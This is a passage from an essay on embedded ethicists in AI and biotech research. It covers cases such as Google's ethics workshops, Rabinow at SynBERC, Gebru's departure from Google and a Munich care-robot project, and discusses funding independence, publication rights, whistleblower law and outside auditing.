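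Most of the 24 failures are reasons why engineers might not take the workshop seriously, because the study aimed to find out what makes engineers trust an ethics exercise. But a team can trust its facilitators, enjoy the discussion and still release a harmful product. Lange and colleagues do list co-optation among the failures, and they warn that ethics may lose its power to challenge a product once people value it mainly as "good for the product".

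It is hard to tell how often this happens, for three reasons. Teams volunteer for the programme, so those least interested in ethics may never take part. The facilitators work for the same company as the engineers, and all the authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind for at least part of the research. Nobody has formally measured the outcomes. Lange and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their findings practitioners' hypotheses. They did find that commitments written into planning documents continued to get attention, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect.

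None of the five workshops described in detail ended with a team dropping a product or feature. These examples were chosen to illustrate problems of facilitation, so this is weak evidence about the programme as a whole. A record of what teams abandoned or redesigned after each workshop would be much more informative.

The workshops also show why a facilitator might not want more power. Some engineers asked whether the facilitators were going to block them for what they said. The facilitators could win them over by explaining that the exercise wasn't punitive. An ethicist with a veto couldn't honestly say that, so engineers would probably tell them less.

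### The dispute at SynBERC

Paul Rabinow's Human Practices programme at SynBERC, the American synthetic biology centre, was more ambitious. Anthropologists, ethicists and biologists were to define problems together and change how they all worked, with "mutual flourishing" as the goal. Rabinow received about $723,000 over five years, or about 3 per cent of the centre's $23.3 million. That share is at the bottom of the range that most accounts give for the genome project's spending on ethics.

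The centre replaced Rabinow as head of its ethics work, and he resigned in 2011. *The New York Times* covered the dispute. Rabinow said the scientists had ignored his warnings about the risks of their research, while the centre said he hadn't done the job it was paying him to do.

Both accounts could be true, because an ethicist can neglect the tasks his employer sets and still be right about a danger. They also imply different ideas of the job. If Rabinow was there as a facilitator, he needed to make himself useful to the biologists and get them to examine their own work. He would have failed in that role if nobody listened to him, even if the scientists were mostly to blame. The centre would also have had to give him regular time with researchers who were willing to change their plans.

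If he was there as a critic, his job was to find risks and report them, whether or not anyone wanted to hear. He would have had to make his warnings specific enough for others to check, but it wouldn't count against him if the scientists ignored them. The centre would have had to answer each warning with reasons and let someone other than the people he was warning decide whether to replace him.

The loss of his position therefore doesn't settle whether he did the job well. It would help to know exactly what he warned about, how the centre replied, and what work it had asked him for. It would also help to know whether the centre complained about missing work before he raised any alarm, which would make its account more believable, or only afterwards, which would make his more believable.

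Whoever was right, Rabinow was in a weak position for a reformer, because he asked more of his hosts than Schuurbiers did and they had more power over him. Fisher and colleagues class Human Practices as dependent on the scientists it worked with for money, accountability or both, and STIR as independent.

### Can one person do both?

Fisher and colleagues advise reformers to spend some time helping with the team's existing aims, and facilitators to sometimes challenge those aims. Helping first and challenging later works fairly well. Schuurbiers helped students with their experiments before he questioned their view of science, and one Google facilitator described the process as "earning the right to push back". In both cases, though, the ethicist raised the challenge only with the researchers.

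Public objection is harder to combine with facilitation, because the ethicist may reveal what people said in confidence. Suppose Mara, the ethicist at the robotics firm, spends two years helping engineers think through their design. They tell her about several near misses with patients because they regard her as a colleague. If she takes these to a newspaper, patients may be safer, but the engineers will feel tricked and the next ethicist will hear about fewer near misses.

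Mara could avoid this by holding both roles from the start. On her first day, she could tell the engineers that she will keep their confidence unless she learns of a serious danger to patients that they refuse to fix, which she would report. People confide in therapists on similar terms, knowing that a therapist may have to warn others about a threat of violence. Some engineers will be more guarded with Mara, but she won't have deceived them. The exception has to be narrow, since engineers won't say much to someone who threatens to go public over every disagreement.

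Mara probably can't help a team reflect and also tell the public whether it reflected well enough, because she would be assessing her own work and judging people whose trust she still needs. Someone who has never depended on the engineers' goodwill should make that judgment.

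## Separate funding, publication rights and dual affiliation

An embedded ethicist who angers her host may lose her income, her permission to publish and her chance of another job. Separate funding means the host doesn't control her salary. Publication rights let her report what she finds, and dual affiliation gives her a second institution to fall back on.

### Who pays the ethicist

Bioethicists were arguing about corporate money long before AI companies hired ethicists. By 2002, drug and biotechnology companies were paying prominent American bioethicists as consultants and funding several university ethics centres. Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, wrote in the London Review of Books that two professional societies had set up a task force on this consulting. Eight of its ten members had done such work. They endorsed it and said they "felt no need" to disclose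 which companies had paid them.

Elliott worried that anyone who profits from advising the powerful has a reason to criticise them only mildly and occasionally. He thought disclosing the payments would only make them look normal. He also wrote that he had never read an ethics article that criticised the industry that funded it. According to Sheldon Rampton, Elliott cited several cases in which companies such as Eli Lilly had used funding to press ethicists to censor or change their views.

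Arthur Caplan, another prominent bioethicist, disagreed. In First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*, he compares these conflicts of interest to those of magazines that accept advertising, and adds that the main problem with corporate money in bioethics is that there isn't enough of it. The comparison does little to support his view, because a good magazine keeps its editors away from the people who sell advertisements, whereas a paid consultant has to do both jobs.

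*Industry Funding and Partiality in Bioethics* (MacDougall, 2013) makes a more careful defence. Judges can't take money from either side because everyone agrees they must be impartial, but public interest lawyers can accept money from the people they represent because everyone expects them to take a side. Bioethicists disagree about which of these they resemble, and some think they should campaign openly for the poor or vulnerable. MacDougall concludes that the field shouldn't adopt funding rules that favour one side of this dispute and may shut out some views.

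In *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists*, Elliott (2013) replies that the rules aim to stop money from compromising a person's professional duties, not to ensure perfect impartiality. He adds that bioethicists have duties as scholars even if nobody thinks of them as judges. He compares MacDougall's argument to giving up showers because nobody can be perfectly clean.

Elliott's argument is stronger for embedded ethicists. A lawyer's partiality does little harm because the court knows whom she represents and the other side has a lawyer too. The patients who will live with a care robot usually have no representative on the team, and they may mistake the company's ethicist for a neutral judge. But MacDougall is right that other funders also create pressures. In a comment under his article, he points out that people in government and non-profit jobs often take cautious positions to advance their careers.

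Separate funding also fails if the host chooses the ethicist. Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, notes that a company can read what bioethicists have published and approach one who already agrees with it. Suppose seven out of ten ethicists would object to a drug trial, and the company invites one of the other three. Even if a charity pays her fee and she gives her honest opinion, the company won't hear an objection.

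### Four years with a care robot

From 2020 to 2024, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists in the Responsible Robotics project worked inside a robotics initiative at the Technical University of Munich without needing its money. The initiative was developing GARMI, a humanoid robot to help care for older people. The project had its own grant from the Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation, a public research institute, which divided the money equally among the university chairs involved, so no discipline controlled another's budget. The grant also paid for two of the roboticists.

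*Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team used this freedom. The roboticists were meeting care workers mainly to win their acceptance. They showed videos of the research, told people there was nothing to fear and had them operate a robot arm. The ethicists and social scientists, who had been observing these sessions, now criticised them because the roboticists learned little about what care workers know. They then brought three roboticists and three nursing experts together to discuss which values should guide the design.

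The project also changed the robot. The lawyers raised the question of who would be accountable if GARMI hurt someone. Investigators would need to reconstruct what had happened, so the roboticists proposed a data recorder. After focus groups with care workers and members of the public, the team decided that people without technical training should be able to understand the recordings, and added a tool that visualizes them.

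This is better evidence of influence than most embedded projects have, but the recorder made the robot safer to use without challenging the plan to build it. The team had joined two years after the initiative began, and its members saw their task as clarifying a social side that they thought the research already had.

The grant didn't keep the team at a distance from their hosts, and they didn't want it to. The doctoral students commiserated about their theses and celebrated each other's achievements. Ethicists and roboticists appeared together at a trade fair and taught a four-day course that doubled as a team retreat. Breuer and colleagues think this trust made the later work possible. That is plausible, but Tomas lost his independence in the synthetic biology laboratory through friendships like these.

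Their paper isn't enough to establish whether this happened in Munich, because roboticists from the host institute co-wrote it. The embedded scholars criticised their hosts, which suggests that they kept some distance, but a jointly written account is unlikely to report a serious quarrel. The funding note also lists LongLeif GaPa, a non-profit company that has supported the robotics initiative. The company may have paid only for the roboticists' share of the work, but readers can't tell.

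Grants run out, too. An ethicist who wants another project needs another host to let her in, and a reputation for causing trouble could make that harder.

### Who can stop publication

A right to publish means that the ethicist decides what appears under her name. An agreement can let the host read the draft first and require it to raise any objections within a set period, such as 30 days. She can then correct mistakes and remove trade secrets, but the decision is still hers, whereas a veto would let the host stop publication altogether.

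Suppose Priya, whose company can block her work, finds that its skin cancer app misses more tumours on dark skin. If the company only had a right to comment, it could point out that she had tested an old version, and she could run the test again. With a veto, it can stop her from publishing a correct result without explaining why. A right to comment can also become a veto if it has no deadline, because the company can hold up publication by never sending its comments.

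Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 resulted partly from a dispute about this difference. Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, had written a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and bias, with colleagues inside and outside Google. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks, and that reviewers then found it ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, including the names of everyone he and another manager had consulted, and said she would otherwise agree on a leaving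 date. He said Google declined and accepted her resignation.

Gebru said that she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her. By her account, a manager read her the objections from a confidential document, and she wanted to discuss her conditions after her holiday. Google instead ended her employment at once, citing an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minority staff. Her supporters at Google said that almost half of papers were submitted for internal review with a day's notice or less.

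Dean may have been right about gaps in the paper, but outside reviewers could have judged those. Google had a commercial interest in the technology the paper criticised, so it was a poor final judge. The paper appeared in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and Google could not stop the co-authors who worked elsewhere from publishing it. Gebru had lost her job by then, which shows that a right to publish does little to protect an ethicist whose employer can dismiss her for using it.

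Outsiders know little about what AI companies' ethicists are allowed to say. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ philosophers, but their contracts aren't public. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter protesting against such agreements.

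### What California's whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would protect some ethicists at companies developing the most advanced AI models if they reported certain dangers. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

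The law would probably protect an ethicist who tests a model and reports that it helps people make biological weapons, but probably not one who warns that a chatbot is making lonely teenagers dependent on it. It also doesn't cover university scholars who aren't the company's employees, or disclosures to newspapers. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what ethicists object to is legal.

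Companies also talk about safety much more than ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found "ethics" or a related word in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website, while "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. An ethicist may therefore be taken more seriously if she presents an objection as a safety risk, which is hard to do when she thinks a product is safe but unfair.

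### Two employers

An ethicist with dual affiliation works inside the host organisation but also belongs to a university, so her career depends less on the host. The university can keep employing her if the host removes her. Her university colleagues, who don't need the project to succeed, can also read her work.

The best evidence comes from other kinds of embedded researcher. Vindrola-Padros, Pape and colleagues (2016), in *The role of embedded research in quality improvement*, reviewed 17 articles about researchers inside hospitals, schools and other organisations, most of whom kept a university affiliation. Some described "in-between-ness". They had commitments to several groups in the host organisation, and these could conflict. Their two employers might reward different work, and universities often gave them little credit for the embedded part. Researchers who felt that a project was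 partly theirs also had to evaluate it independently.

One education researcher worked as an equal with the project manager, as a junior with some staff, and at other times with no tie to the project team. This helped him gather views from several levels of the organisation. An ethicist could do the same, although people who confide in her may wonder which role she is in.

These articles are mostly researchers' reflections on their own jobs. They are good evidence that loyalties conflict, but not of how often a university post leads someone to publish a finding the host dislikes. Hosts could still restrict publication, for example where they owned the intellectual property.

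The ethicist and her host can settle some of these conflicts by signing an agreement before either knows what she will find. It should cover who owns her notes and data, how long the host may take to comment, which dangers she may report to outsiders, and who pays her if the host ends the project early. The university should sign it too, because a company will find it harder to pressure an institution than one researcher.

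Dual affiliation doesn't protect an ethicist's independence when both institutions have the same interests. In Munich, the same university employed most of the embedded scholars and ran the robotics initiative. Elliott wrote in a 2002 article that bioethics or health-law centres at universities including Stanford, Toronto and Pennsylvania took money from drug or biotechnology companies. A university that hopes for a large donation from an AI company may not defend an ethicist who embarrasses the company. The ethicist's university post also has to be secure, and a doctoral student on a two-year contract has much less security than a professor.

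### Protection without power

Even if Mara has a university salary, a right to publish and a permanent post elsewhere, the robotics firm can listen to her objections and still sell the robot.

The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had this problem without the protections. Their coworkers were mostly friendly, but the interviewees usually lacked the authority to change a product before launch, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Another had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by preventing it, and never found any.

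Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships this persuasion depended on; one intern had three bosses in three months. Dave, a worker in the study, left his company because he expected to become the whistleblower, without protection, if something went wrong. A few interviewees, however, described mandatory assessments that could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. The study is small and predates much of the present AI boom, but it shows why an ethicist's courage or charm is a poor substitute for a formal role in decisions.

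Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, propose a way to tell whether a company's ethics office has such a role. They call an office symbolic if it advertises ethical values without promoting them in practice. An office has power, in their account, if it helps the organisation to cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace and is so central that closing it would quickly disrupt the main work. Their questions for investigators include:

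- Can the office refuse to approve a project, and has it ever done so?
- Do other departments follow its requirements?
- Are its budget and staff large enough for the amount of AI work it oversees?
- Can current and former employees freely criticise the company?
- Who can dismiss the office's members, and for what reasons?

Google's external AI council, which the company dissolved in 2019 after nine days, would have done badly on these questions. Its unpaid members were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google could ignore.

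Biddle and colleagues argue that an office without power is merely symbolic. That seems too strong, since the scholars in Munich helped to change a robot without being able to block anything. The argument is more convincing when a company advertises its ethics office as a safeguard, because a safeguard should still work when the company would rather ignore it. But a powerful office can also be co-opted. Biddle and colleagues describe one that makes researchers obtain proper consent from their subjects while helping the company to cover up misconduct, and its power makes it more dangerous.

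Competition may weaken an ethics office that once had influence. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. All four had visible ethics or safety structures, but these were often advisory and had little power to change strategic decisions under pressure. Frimpong argues that the race to release products leaves reviewers with less time and authority, even if nobody rejects their values.

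The interviews by Ali and colleagues support this, since several workers said that launch deadlines pushed ethics aside. But Frimpong's study can't show that competition was the cause, because all four companies faced strong competition and there were no others to compare them with. One person also coded all the documents. Frimpong chose the companies partly for their known controversies, and counted Microsoft as support for the argument despite finding less visible conflict there.

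### An adviser inside and an auditor outside

A veto would give Mara power, but engineers would probably confide in her less. The work could instead be split between two people. Mara would advise the team and keep a record of each serious objection, the company's answer and any change it promised. An outside auditor would read the record every year, interview engineers, check whether the company had kept its promises and publish the results. On her first day, Mara would tell the engineers what goes into the record.

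Elliott doubts that anyone can audit ethics in this way. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Reading "White Coat, Black Hat"*, a review of his book, he points out that outsiders can detect an accountant who ignores false figures, but that ethicists disagree for many legitimate reasons, so it is hard to tell whether an argument or money changed an ethicist's mind. The reviewer replies that people can at least ask the ethicist for the argument that changed her mind.

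An auditor can also check many things without settling moral disputes. If Mara warned that the robot misunderstands patients with slurred speech, and the company promised to test it with 50 such patients, the auditor can find out whether the tests took place. But an auditor has no special authority to answer the moral question of whether anyone should build the robot.

Auditors can be ignored too. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Auditors can also depend financially on the companies they examine. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, also earned large consulting fees from Enron. A regulator could reduce this dependence by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy on the whole industry.
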